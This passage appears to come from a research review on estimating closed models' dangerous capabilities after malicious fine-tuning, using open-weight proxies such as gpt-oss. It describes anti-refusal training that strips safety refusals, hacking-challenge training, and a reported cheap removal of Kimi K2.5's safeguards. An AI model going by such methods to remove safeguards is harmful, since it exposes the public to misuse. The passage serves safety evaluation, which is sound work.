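For the hacking study, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges that were high-school level, college level or had no difficulty rating, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They used Cybench, a separate public benchmark, to decide when to stop training.

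The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could search the web. Because solutions to public challenges are often online, Wallace and colleagues used o3 to list sites with solutions or source code and blocked them all. They also blocked pages that contained a challenge's answer and, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

Training seemed to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the new score was within the confidence interval of the old one. The tuned model scored 3 points lower than o3, according to the model card.

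The choice of metric may hide part of the gain. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. If a model solves a challenge in 2 of the 16 attempts, its pass@12 is already 95%. Training that raised this to 12 of 16 would add only 5 points to pass@12, but would raise pass@1 from 12.5% to 75%. That difference would matter a lot to an attacker who gets one chance. Pass@12 is better for detecting whether training makes new challenges solvable, and OpenAI found little gain by that measure.

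A harder test used five simulated networks, in which the model had to plan an attack and chain several steps, such as exploiting a web server to obtain login details and then using them to reach another machine. Every model scored 0% without hints, so the test could rule out a large improvement from training but not a small one. Wallace and colleagues' paper implies some successes with hints, but the model card reports none.

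Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the weak result. The original gpt-oss never refused on the hacking tests, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing rarely helped either, since the tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general skills at long tasks. The model wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood time limits, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. It had already been trained extensively in such skills, so training on another 264 hacking challenges made little difference.

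They also tried methods other than RL:

- They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a precursor of o3. In case the other model's style was disrupting its reasoning, they also had gpt-oss reword the examples first.
- At each step, they asked gpt-oss for several possible next actions and had it choose the best.
- They gave it more attempts at each challenge.

None of these brought more than 4 points of improvement or would have raised gpt-oss to o3's level. To estimate how many attempts it would take to reach 75% on the professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

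pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If attempts are independent, α is 1. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, α is smaller and extra attempts help less. With *p* at 20%, for example, reaching 75% takes 7 attempts if α is 1 but 39 if α is 0.5. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve gives 367 attempts. An attacker searching open-source code for weaknesses might be able to afford that many, but 367 attempts on a live system would be hard to hide.

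### What the results imply about o3

The study provides the three scores that the transfer rules start from. It doesn't show whether the rules' estimates are accurate, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give o3 any of the biology or hacking training.

In biology, an evaluator could easily misread the three scores. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, and o3 could browse in OpenAI's biology tests. o3's score already includes the benefits of helpful-only training and browsing, which produced most of gpt-oss's gain, so adding the whole gain to o3's score would count them twice. Only the part of the gain that came from the biology data could carry over to o3, and that part seems to have been small.

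The hacking result is harder to interpret. Since gpt-oss gained almost nothing, every transfer rule predicts that o3 would gain almost nothing too. But if gpt-oss fails because it manages time poorly, teaching it more about exploits can't help much. o3 did better on the same challenges, possibly because it makes fewer such mistakes. If so, a larger share of its remaining failures might come from a lack of hacking knowledge, and the same training might help it more. This is speculation, but training o3 on the 264 challenges would have tested it.

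The comparisons are more reliable where the tuned gpt-oss loses than where it wins. It had extra training and o3 didn't, so where o3 still wins, o3 is very probably the more capable model. The tuned gpt-oss did better than the other open models on several biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues hadn't given those models extra training and point out that those models' results underestimate what they could do. The researchers partly corrected for this with DeepSeek R1 by also testing Perplexity Deep Research, which appears to be R1 with browsing added.

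The scores aren't an upper limit for gpt-oss itself either. The training sets were fairly small and had gaps. For instance, they covered cryptography well but contained no real vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. The tools were simple, and other researchers have had better results when a main agent delegates work to several others. Wallace and colleagues also didn't try further pretraining on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out. They think this might have added more than RL did, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

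### The comparison with o4-mini

OpenAI did give one closed model, o4-mini, part of the same training. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biological material and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. It hadn't made the same cut for o4-mini, which had similar scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA and AIME. To see whether the missing data mattered, Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss and compared the two on biology. They expected o4-mini to do better, but the scores were similar.

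This is encouraging for a proxy study. An open model and a closed one with similar general ability reached similar levels in a dangerous field after the same training, even though one had seen about half as much of the relevant data. An evaluator who had used gpt-oss to estimate o4-mini's biology score without refusals would have been about right.

However, anti-refusal training only reveals what a model can already do and doesn't teach it any biology, so the comparison can't show whether the two models would learn equally well from new biology data. An evaluator would also want each model's score before the training, because similar final scores don't imply similar gains. If one model had refused more often at the start, it would have gained more from the training.

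The two models are also unusually alike, because the same company built both and trained gpt-oss to reason with RL techniques similar to those behind o3. An outside evaluator will often have to pair a Chinese open model with an American closed one without knowing what data went into either. The two OpenAI models still differed on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall without browsing, where OpenAI measured 16.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 23.4% for o4-mini. That gap would matter less if the biology tests depend more on reasoning than on recall, or if the models could look facts up.

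Halving the data may be too small a change to detect. Suppose a biology score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in biology text. Halving the text would then lower the score by only about 3 points, and some of OpenAI's tests have confidence intervals several points wide. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not get quick results by training gpt-oss further on biology text. That may be true of the ordinary biology text, which OpenAI had cut by half, but the comparison is weaker evidence about the most hazardous material, all of which OpenAI had tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, and they suspect that success depends on how developers filter the data.

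OpenAI has more evidence of this kind than it has published. It first tried the whole method on o4-mini, including the training meant to raise dangerous capabilities, and showed preliminary results to outside reviewers. The paper reports o4-mini's results only after anti-refusal training. Comparing o4-mini and gpt-oss after the full training would come much closer to measuring how well a gain transfers, although OpenAI changed some of the data before the final run on gpt-oss.

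### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. METR, which published its account in October 2025, had seen an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of o4-mini's tests after malicious fine-tuning. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text of its account. METR reports that these conditions didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI required it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

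The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also didn't consider what might happen if a group with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up, retrained gpt-oss and released the result for others to build on.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The model card gives only a total for all the reviewers, with 11 of 22 recommendations adopted.

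Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. At the time, o3 had beaten the experts on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model that also passed it might count as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to train on more data resembling it. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected one. It also added the synthetic protocol errors to the training data. Without the review, a weak ProtocolQA score would have been less convincing, because OpenAI might not have trained the model for the task.

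OpenAI turned down a reviewer's suggestion to measure what someone could achieve by asking a closed model first and using gpt-oss only when the closed model refused, as real attackers might. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little because, in most of its tests, closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks.

METR's remaining objection is that OpenAI concluded the tuned gpt-oss was below High without publishing the scores that would have put it above. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI answered that it has thresholds fixed in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the limit. Anyone who uses a proxy to argue that a closed model is safe faces the same problem. Even an accurate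 estimate of the closed model's score after training is of little use without a stated level at which the score becomes dangerous.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

No developer of a leading 2026 open-weight model seems to have published a comparable study. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, argues that developers should not release any open-weight model without first testing the worst that adversarial fine-tuning can achieve. The public tests of this year's models mostly don't include this.

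The most similar work is on Kimi K2.5. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that Yong and colleagues removed the model's safeguards in April 2026 with about $500 of fine-tuning, and that the model appears to have kept nearly all its capabilities. This account is second-hand, but the cost is plausible because a short SFT run needs little computation. If the account is right, an attacker can repeat the anti-refusal part of OpenAI's study for a tiny fraction of a seven-figure budget.

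Government testers haven't filled the gap, since CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. This may not have mattered much for exploit development. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that gave it up to 300 turns to build a working exploit. As with gpt-oss, removing refusals would probably add little to its exploit scores, so a large gain would have to come from better hacking or better work on long tasks. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, so it has less to gain from anti-refusal training in biology than a model that refuses nearly everything.

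## How architecture, pretraining and post-training change the gain

The transfer rules use only scores, so they assume that two models with the same starting score will respond alike to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found two that responded differently. They trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores and got the same RL training: 250 steps, with four attempts at each puzzle. Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. If Llama had been the proxy and Qwen the model being estimated, any of the rules would have predicted about half the true score.

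### Reasoning habits from pretraining

Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difference to four behaviours in the models' written reasoning: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails, dividing a problem into steps, and working backwards from the goal. Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. RL can only reinforce behaviour that appears in successful attempts, so it had little to reinforce in Llama. Using a larger model doesn't necessarily solve this, since Llama-3.1-70B showed more of these behaviours overall but still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

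To test the explanation, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the habits. After the same RL, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the habits. Placeholder text of the same length didn't help, and Llama stayed at 30–35%. Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web pages filtered to contain more of the habits.

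If the proxy lacks such habits, that is another reason to do SFT before RL, because its gain will otherwise be too small to represent a target that already reasons well. Today's reasoning models have presumably all learned to check their work, so this difference probably matters less than it did in early 2025. Similar differences may remain on long tasks, such as hacking, where managing time poorly and abandoning approaches held gpt-oss back.

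### Gains from random rewards

RL normally works because the rewards show which attempts were right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) removed that information by assigning rewards at random, then tested the trained models on MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. In the conference version of the paper, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model with extra mathematical training, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models and OLMo, another open-weight family, often gained nothing from random rewards, and some got worse.

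Shao and colleagues' explanation involves a detail of GRPO, a common RL algorithm. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Each attempt gets an advantage *A*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For each token, training then maximises

min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

where *r* is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clip function keeps *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. It stops one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. After a 20% fall, only upward pushes remain.

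With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally common, and without clipping their effects would cancel out on average. Clipping upsets this balance for tokens to which the model already gives a high probability, so the model ends up doing more of what it already tended to do. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach an impossible 1.02 to hit the upper limit, so it can be pushed up after falling past the lower limit but never gets the matching push down. A token with a probability of 0.5 can hit both limits, at 0.4 and 0.6, so it stays roughly where it was.

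One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in code, where the model writes something like a Python program and works out the result without running it. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with spurious rewards. Its score rose because this model's answers are more often right when it reasons in code. The same training has nothing comparable to amplify in a model without a habit that is both common and useful.

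### Memorised tests and low baselines

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept that clipping favours probable tokens but think it brought out memorised answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test newer than the Qwen model, neither model completed any of the problems.

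They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems that can't have appeared in its pretraining data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from inside the model. It identified neurons in the middle layers of the trained Qwen model that seem to trigger the recall of stored answers. Strengthening or weakening the neurons' effect could raise or lower scores on the two tests the researchers considered contaminated. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. But the researchers treated every question that went from wrong to right as memorised, which assumes part of what they wanted to prove. One of the two tests was also MinervaMath,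 where Wu and colleagues had found almost no memorisation.

A third explanation is that the untrained model was better than it looked. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than Qwen's developers or standardised tests had. Quite a few of the trained models scored below the correct starting score. The usual causes were unsuitable prompts, output limits that were too short, and programs that failed to find the answer in the model's text. Shao and colleagues themselves report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt improved the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4%, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

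In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both the clipping and the contamination explanations. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and random rewards often worked better without it. They also got gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B and in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, but not in the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They conclude that a model's strength matters more than its family. However, they note that both the original Llama and R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the Llama result is weaker evidence against contamination than it seems. Their theory explains why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but doesn't really explain why such a model improves.

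The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open because these studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It adds that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a contest newer than the Qwen model. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards also did little for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH when the training prompts came from general conversations instead of mathematics.

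An evaluator can correct for these effects without knowing which explanation is right. If training only made the proxy use an existing habit more often, the target will gain from the same training only if it has such a habit and underuses it. If the proxy recalled memorised answers, the gain isn't ability. If its starting score was too low, a better prompt would remove the apparent gain. Training a second copy of the proxy with random rewards helps to detect all three. In the Qwen case, random rewards produced 21.4 of the 29.1 points, so only about 8 depended on the grading. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often unpublished and so harder to memorise, but this doesn't apply to public hacking challenges.

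### The same examples in different models

The effects of SFT also vary between models. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi et al., 2025) trained twelve models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of ten datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. It reports results mainly for ten of the models, on twelve tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

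The pattern was similar across models, especially within a family. Two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat, helped with most tests, while FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, usually hurt. But some models improved with almost every dataset, and others hardly improved.

The relations among tests were similar in all the models. If a dataset improved scores on one mathematics test, it usually improved scores on the other. The relations among datasets varied much more from model to model. Two datasets could have similar effects in one model and unrelated or opposite effects in another.

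A proxy is therefore a better guide to which abilities improve together than to which training data work best. An evaluator who tries several datasets on the proxy learns which works best for the proxy. Someone with the target's weights could run the same search on the target and might choose different data, so a transfer rule that assumes the same data may underestimate the gain on the target.

Harada and colleagues found that perplexity strongly predicted the gain. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and equals *e* raised to the average loss per token. Datasets with lower perplexity for a given model generally improved it more. Zeng and colleagues found that a similar measure was a poor guide, but the two findings are compatible. Zeng and colleagues compared different models on the same ordinary text, whereas Harada and colleagues compared different training datasets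 for the same model.

If the target's interface returns token probabilities, an evaluator can check whether the target predicts the planned training data about as well as the proxy does. But Harada and colleagues used only models without any post-training, so their results may not carry over to a closed model that has had a lot of it.

### Smaller gains after heavy post-training

A model that has already had a lot of RL may gain less from more of it, partly because easy problems stop providing a training signal. The model learns as little from a problem when every attempt succeeds as when every attempt fails. If each of 16 attempts has a 90% chance of success, all 16 succeed about 19% of the time. At a 99% chance, that rises to about 85%. New, harder problems would restore the signal, but they may be difficult to find in a specialised field.

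Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many published models under uniform conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B are especially useful to compare here because they have the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-1.5B by fine-tuning the Qwen model on answers from DeepSeek's own reasoning model. Other groups have since trained both further with RL, and the table gives scores before and after RL for three of the resulting models. OlympiadBench and AIME are harder than MATH-500.

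| Starting model | RL model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero | 51.7 → 73.5 | 26.0 → 37.2 | 11.3 → 16.0 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 84.9 → 84.2 | 52.4 → 51.8 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 84.9 → 87.8 | 52.4 → 55.5 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |

Most RL models built on R1-Distill showed no significant improvement, including Open-RS3, whose developers had reported large gains. A ceiling on scores doesn't fully explain this, because on OlympiadBench RL multiplied the undistilled model's odds of success by about 1.7 but the distilled model's by only 1.1, even with DeepScaleR. The distilled model could still improve, since DeepScaleR gained more points than Oat-Zero on both AIME contests, but fewer training methods improved it. The RL methods also differed, so this comparison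 doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

SFT on a stronger model's reasoning can still greatly improve a model that has already been post-trained. OpenThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on R1's reasoning, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the original. A proxy study shouldn't assume that a frontier model would gain as much, because a target as good as the model that wrote the examples has little to learn from them.

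Evidence from newer work is mixed. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), RL after thorough SFT raised a model's score on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics from 46.7% to 48.5%. RL without that SFT raised the score from 21.7% to 24.9%. The gain was smaller after SFT, but neither gain was large. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) suggests that a better SFT model leaves fewer errors for RL to correct, at least among models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and warns against generalising from this.

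In other cases, earlier fine-tuning makes RL more effective. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a model that improved faster under RL and ended with a higher score when it first had SFT based on reference solutions, which made it succeed occasionally on hard problems. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that RL largely failed on a small Qwen model that almost never produced the wanted answer at the start. RL had failed in a similar way on some of Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models. However, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a finding that versions of a model with higher scores after SFT can end up weaker after identical RL.

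Post-training also affects which problems a model learns to solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined eighteen RL and distillation runs that started from either Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B or R1-Distill-1.5B, and measured how much each run improved on each competition problem that its starting model rarely solved. Runs from the same starting model largely improved on the same problems, even when different groups used different algorithms. The average gains per problem had a correlation of only 0.25 between the two starting models.

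Since the two models share their pretraining and architecture, this suggests that distillation alone can largely change which problems later training fixes. Part of the difference may come from Duan's test conditions, because one group of models could write answers ten times as long as the other group's. In a proxy study, the overall gain might therefore transfer to the target even if the list of newly solved problems doesn't, so evaluators should be wary of claims that a target would learn a particular dangerous step because the proxy did.

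The proxy should at least have had the same kinds of post-training as the target. A closed reasoning model has probably had a great deal of RL, so a base model that has had none is likely to gain more from added RL than the target would. The reasoning version released by the base model's developer is usually a better proxy, though it may not have had the same amount of RL as the target. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, guesses that post-training took 1–3% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 and 10–30% for o3. He points out that academic experiments use far less RL than leading companies do. RL at the companies' scale might teach new behaviour that these small experiments don't.

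### Architecture, precision and tokenisers

There is much less evidence about architecture. Researchers have mostly compared complete models, which differ in many ways at once, so most of the effects below are suspected rather than measured.

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Most of each layer is split into subnetworks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer has 128 experts and uses four per token, so each expert processes on average one in 32 tokens, or about 31,000 from a dataset of a million. Specialist text may go mainly to a few experts, which then learn a lot while the others learn almost nothing.

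When a mixture-of-experts model is trained with RL, an update can change which experts the router picks for the same token. The token's probability may then jump for reasons unrelated to the reward, which can make training unstable. If an evaluator takes an unstable run as evidence that the model can't improve, their estimate for the target will be too low. It is unclear whether mixture-of-experts models gain less than ordinary ones when the training is run well.

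Some developers publish weights only in low precision. OpenAI released most of gpt-oss's weights in a format that uses roughly four bits each. To train such a model fully, an evaluator first converts the weights to 16 bits. Converting them back may undo some of the training, because the four-bit format has only a few possible values. After scaling, the largest positive ones are 3, 4 and 6, so a weight that training raises from 4 to 4.8 rounds back to 4. The evaluator should test the model in 16 bits both before and after training, or the change of format may look like part of the gain. The loss from rounding is easy to measure on the trained proxy, but the result applies only to that model and format.

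OpenAI released gpt-oss only after post-training, without a base checkpoint, so outsiders can't see how much that post-training had already improved the model or try another kind from the same starting point. The comparison between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B was possible only because the weights of both are public.

Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ between developers. A hacking command might be three tokens for one model and eight for another, so the same token limit allows them different amounts of work. Harada and colleagues found that perplexity mattered more than how well the tokeniser suited the training data. However, perplexity per token isn't comparable between models with different tokenisers, so evaluators should instead divide the total loss over the text by its number of characters.

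### What an outsider can match

Developers of closed models publish little about pretraining data, architecture or the amount of post-training. Evaluators can still compare some relevant properties by testing both the open-weight model and the closed one.

| Property | How an evaluator can compare the models |
|---|---|
| Starting score | Run the same test with suitable prompts and output limits for each model |
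| Success over many attempts | Make the same number of repeated attempts with both |
| Memorised questions | Show part of each published question and check whether the model completes it |
| Reasoning habits | Count them in the written reasoning, if the developer shows it |
| Familiarity with the training text | Compare the loss per character, if the interface gives token probabilities |
| Earlier SFT and RL | Match the kind of model, such as one that reasons at length; the amount is usually unknown |
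| Pretraining data, number of experts, numerical precision | No direct check unless the developer publishes them |

Pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, is particularly useful for predicting the gain from RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared pass@*k* before RL with the results afterwards and suggests it as an indicator of whether RL will help that takes little compute. Suppose the proxy and target both succeed in 5% of attempts on a set of problems. If the proxy solves every problem occasionally, while the target always solves the same few and never the rest, the target will probably gain less from RL.

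The test for memorised questions works on closed models because it needs only text. A positive result is strong evidence of contamination, but a negative result is weaker evidence against it, since a chat model may output a request for the rest of the question instead of completing it.

### Several families instead of one proxy

Because some causes can't be matched, the practical remedy is to train several proxies from different model families and report all the results. Shao et al. and Wu et al. both recommend testing RL methods on several families.

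Suppose three proxies all start at 40% and the target starts at 50%. After the same training, the proxies score 46%, 55% and 65%. The odds rule then gives estimates of about 56%, 65% and 74% for the target. Reporting only the average, 65%, would hide how much the result depends on the choice of proxy. If the threshold for concern were 70%, only the third proxy's estimate would exceed it.

The proxies need to be as independent as possible. Harada and colleagues found similar gains within families, so a second Qwen model adds less information than a first Mistral model. A Llama model trained on R1's answers is also less independent of other models trained on them, whatever their family. The evaluator should use the same data and tests for all the proxies but find good training settings for each, since a learning rate that suits one model may ruin another. Running each proxy at least twice shows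 how much of the spread comes from chance.

The range of gains across a few model families is not a confidence interval for the target's gain. If the gains of the target and *n* proxies were independent draws from the same distribution, the target's gain would fall outside the proxies' range with probability 2/(*n* + 1). With three proxies, that probability is one in two, and the chance that the target would gain more than all of them is one in four. With nine, the chance of a larger gain falls to one in ten. Even these figures assume that closed models respond to training like open ones, although their developers may have used better data and much more RL.

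## Extrapolating from a series of open models to a stronger closed one

Proxies from several families show how much the gain varies among models of similar ability. But the target is usually stronger than all of them, so the evaluator also needs to know whether the gain grows or shrinks as models improve. Each transfer rule includes an assumption about this. The evaluator can instead fine-tune a series of open models, from weak to strong, and extend the trend to the target.

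### Fitting a curve to the series

The method has five steps:

1. Choose open models that cover a wide range of ability, preferably from several families and with similar kinds of post-training.
2. Place them and the target on one scale of ability, using the same tests under the same conditions.
3. Fine-tune every open model on the same data and measure its score afterwards.
4. Fit a curve that gives the tuned score as a function of ability.
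5. Read the curve at the target's ability.

A simple curve for the fourth step is

*y* = *A* / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* + *bx*)))

where *y* is the tuned score, *x* is ability before tuning, *A* is the highest score any model could reach, *b* sets the steepness and *a* shifts the curve left or right. Suppose *x* is the logarithm of a model's odds of success on the same test before tuning. If *A* is 100% and *b* is 1, this curve is the odds rule. With a series, the evaluator can estimate *b* instead of assuming it. A value below 1 means that training multiplies a strong model's odds by less than a weak model's. *x* can also be a general index of ability, which helps when the untuned models all score zero on the test.

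In the invented example below, an evaluator has tuned four open models and fits two curves with different maximum scores. One allows a perfect score, while the other assumes that 40% of the questions will remain unsolvable, perhaps because they need a tool that the test doesn't provide.

| Model | Ability before tuning | Tuned score | Curve with a 100% ceiling | Curve with a 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
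| Open 1 | 100 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Open 2 | 110 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Open 3 | 120 | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Open 4 | 130 | 40% | 40% | 39% |
| Target | 150 | Unknown | 65% | 53% |

Both curves pass within a point of every open model's score. If the test has 200 questions, each score has a standard error of 2 to 3.5 points, so the data can't show which curve is right. But the two estimates for the target model are 12 points apart, and if the threshold for concern is 60%, the choice of curve determines whether the estimate exceeds it. The evaluator should report both estimates.

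### Placing a closed model on the scale

The second step needs a scale that works across developers, which training compute does not, and outsiders rarely know the training compute of closed models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built a scale from benchmark scores. They collected the scores of 77 open base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three sums captured about 97% of the variation. The first, a weighted average of all the tests, captured nearly 80%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third emphasised programming.

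These sums are a model's ability scores, *S*. Two relations connect them to other quantities:

log-odds of success on a new task = *β* · *S* + *α*

*S* = *θ* × log(training compute) + *ν*

The first equation uses the same *β* and *α* for all models, while *θ* and *ν* in the second differ between families. Only the second equation includes compute, so an evaluator can place a closed model on the scale from its benchmark scores alone. Ruan and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were among the top tenth of models on two agent benchmarks. They held out that top tenth and accurately predicted its results from models that scored more than 10% lower.

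Public scores are enough only if everyone has run the benchmarks the same way. The method also does not correct for contamination, so a model that has memorised a benchmark will rank too high on the scale.

Ruan and colleagues applied something close to the series method to prompting. They fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without step-by-step reasoning and another to scores with it, so the distance between the curves is the gain from that reasoning. Both curves, when fitted to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, predicted the scores of 30 larger models fairly well. Fitting them to twelve well-chosen models worked nearly as well as using all 47, which matters a lot if an evaluator has to fine-tune each one. They didn't try fine-tuning and list it as future work.

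The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up on tasks where ability had seemed to appear abruptly. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, adds differences between model families to scaling laws of this kind. An evaluator could estimate how a closed family's scores differ from those of other families before fine-tuning, but not after fine-tuning if nobody outside the company can fine-tune any of its models.

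### Skills that no untuned model shows

On some tests, models do no better than chance until they pass a certain level of ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured that level by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text. They found that fine-tuning lets weaker models beat chance, and that more fine-tuning data lets even weaker ones do so. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed similarly, both before and after fine-tuning.

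For a model with pretraining loss *L*, tuned on *D* examples, they used the formula

score = *A* × max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*, with *E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *B* is the score from guessing and *E*(*D*) is the threshold. They fully fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA 3B, an open model, on different amounts of data to see how the threshold moved. Extending that trend down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gave the loss at which untuned models should start to succeed. They then checked the forecast against the 7B and 13B versions.

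All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true threshold, the standard for success. To see how early they could have made the forecasts, they repeated the fit without the strongest 3B checkpoints. The table shows how many times more compute went into training the first untuned model with the skill than into training the best model in the earliest successful fit.

| Test | Subject | Lead in training compute |
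|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from still weaker checkpoints failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise, so the lead of 3.9 times is slightly overstated.

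The standard of 0.1 nats is also fairly generous. On APPS, a hard programming test on which even Llama 2 70B solved only 0.16% of problems, Snell and colleagues put the threshold 0.15 nats beyond that model. They convert this to a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), 4.6 times as many as Llama 2 70B. They had no such model to check this on.

These forecasts cover what stronger models can do without tuning, while a proxy study needs the target's score with tuning. They are still useful when the odds rule fails because the untuned proxy scores zero. If several proxies begin to succeed at a task only after tuning, a somewhat stronger target may be able to do it without tuning.

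Under the formula, a weak proxy can also understate the gain. Suppose tuning moves the threshold from a loss of 1.8 to 2.0, and each 0.1 below the threshold adds 10 points above guessing. A proxy with a loss of 1.9 goes from 0 to 10 points, while a target with a loss of 1.7 goes from 10 to 30, twice the gain. Any model with a loss below 1.8 gains the same 20 points, so the rule of adding points would be right between two such models. However, Snell and colleagues chose the formula to locate the threshold, so the constant gain beyond it is an assumption.

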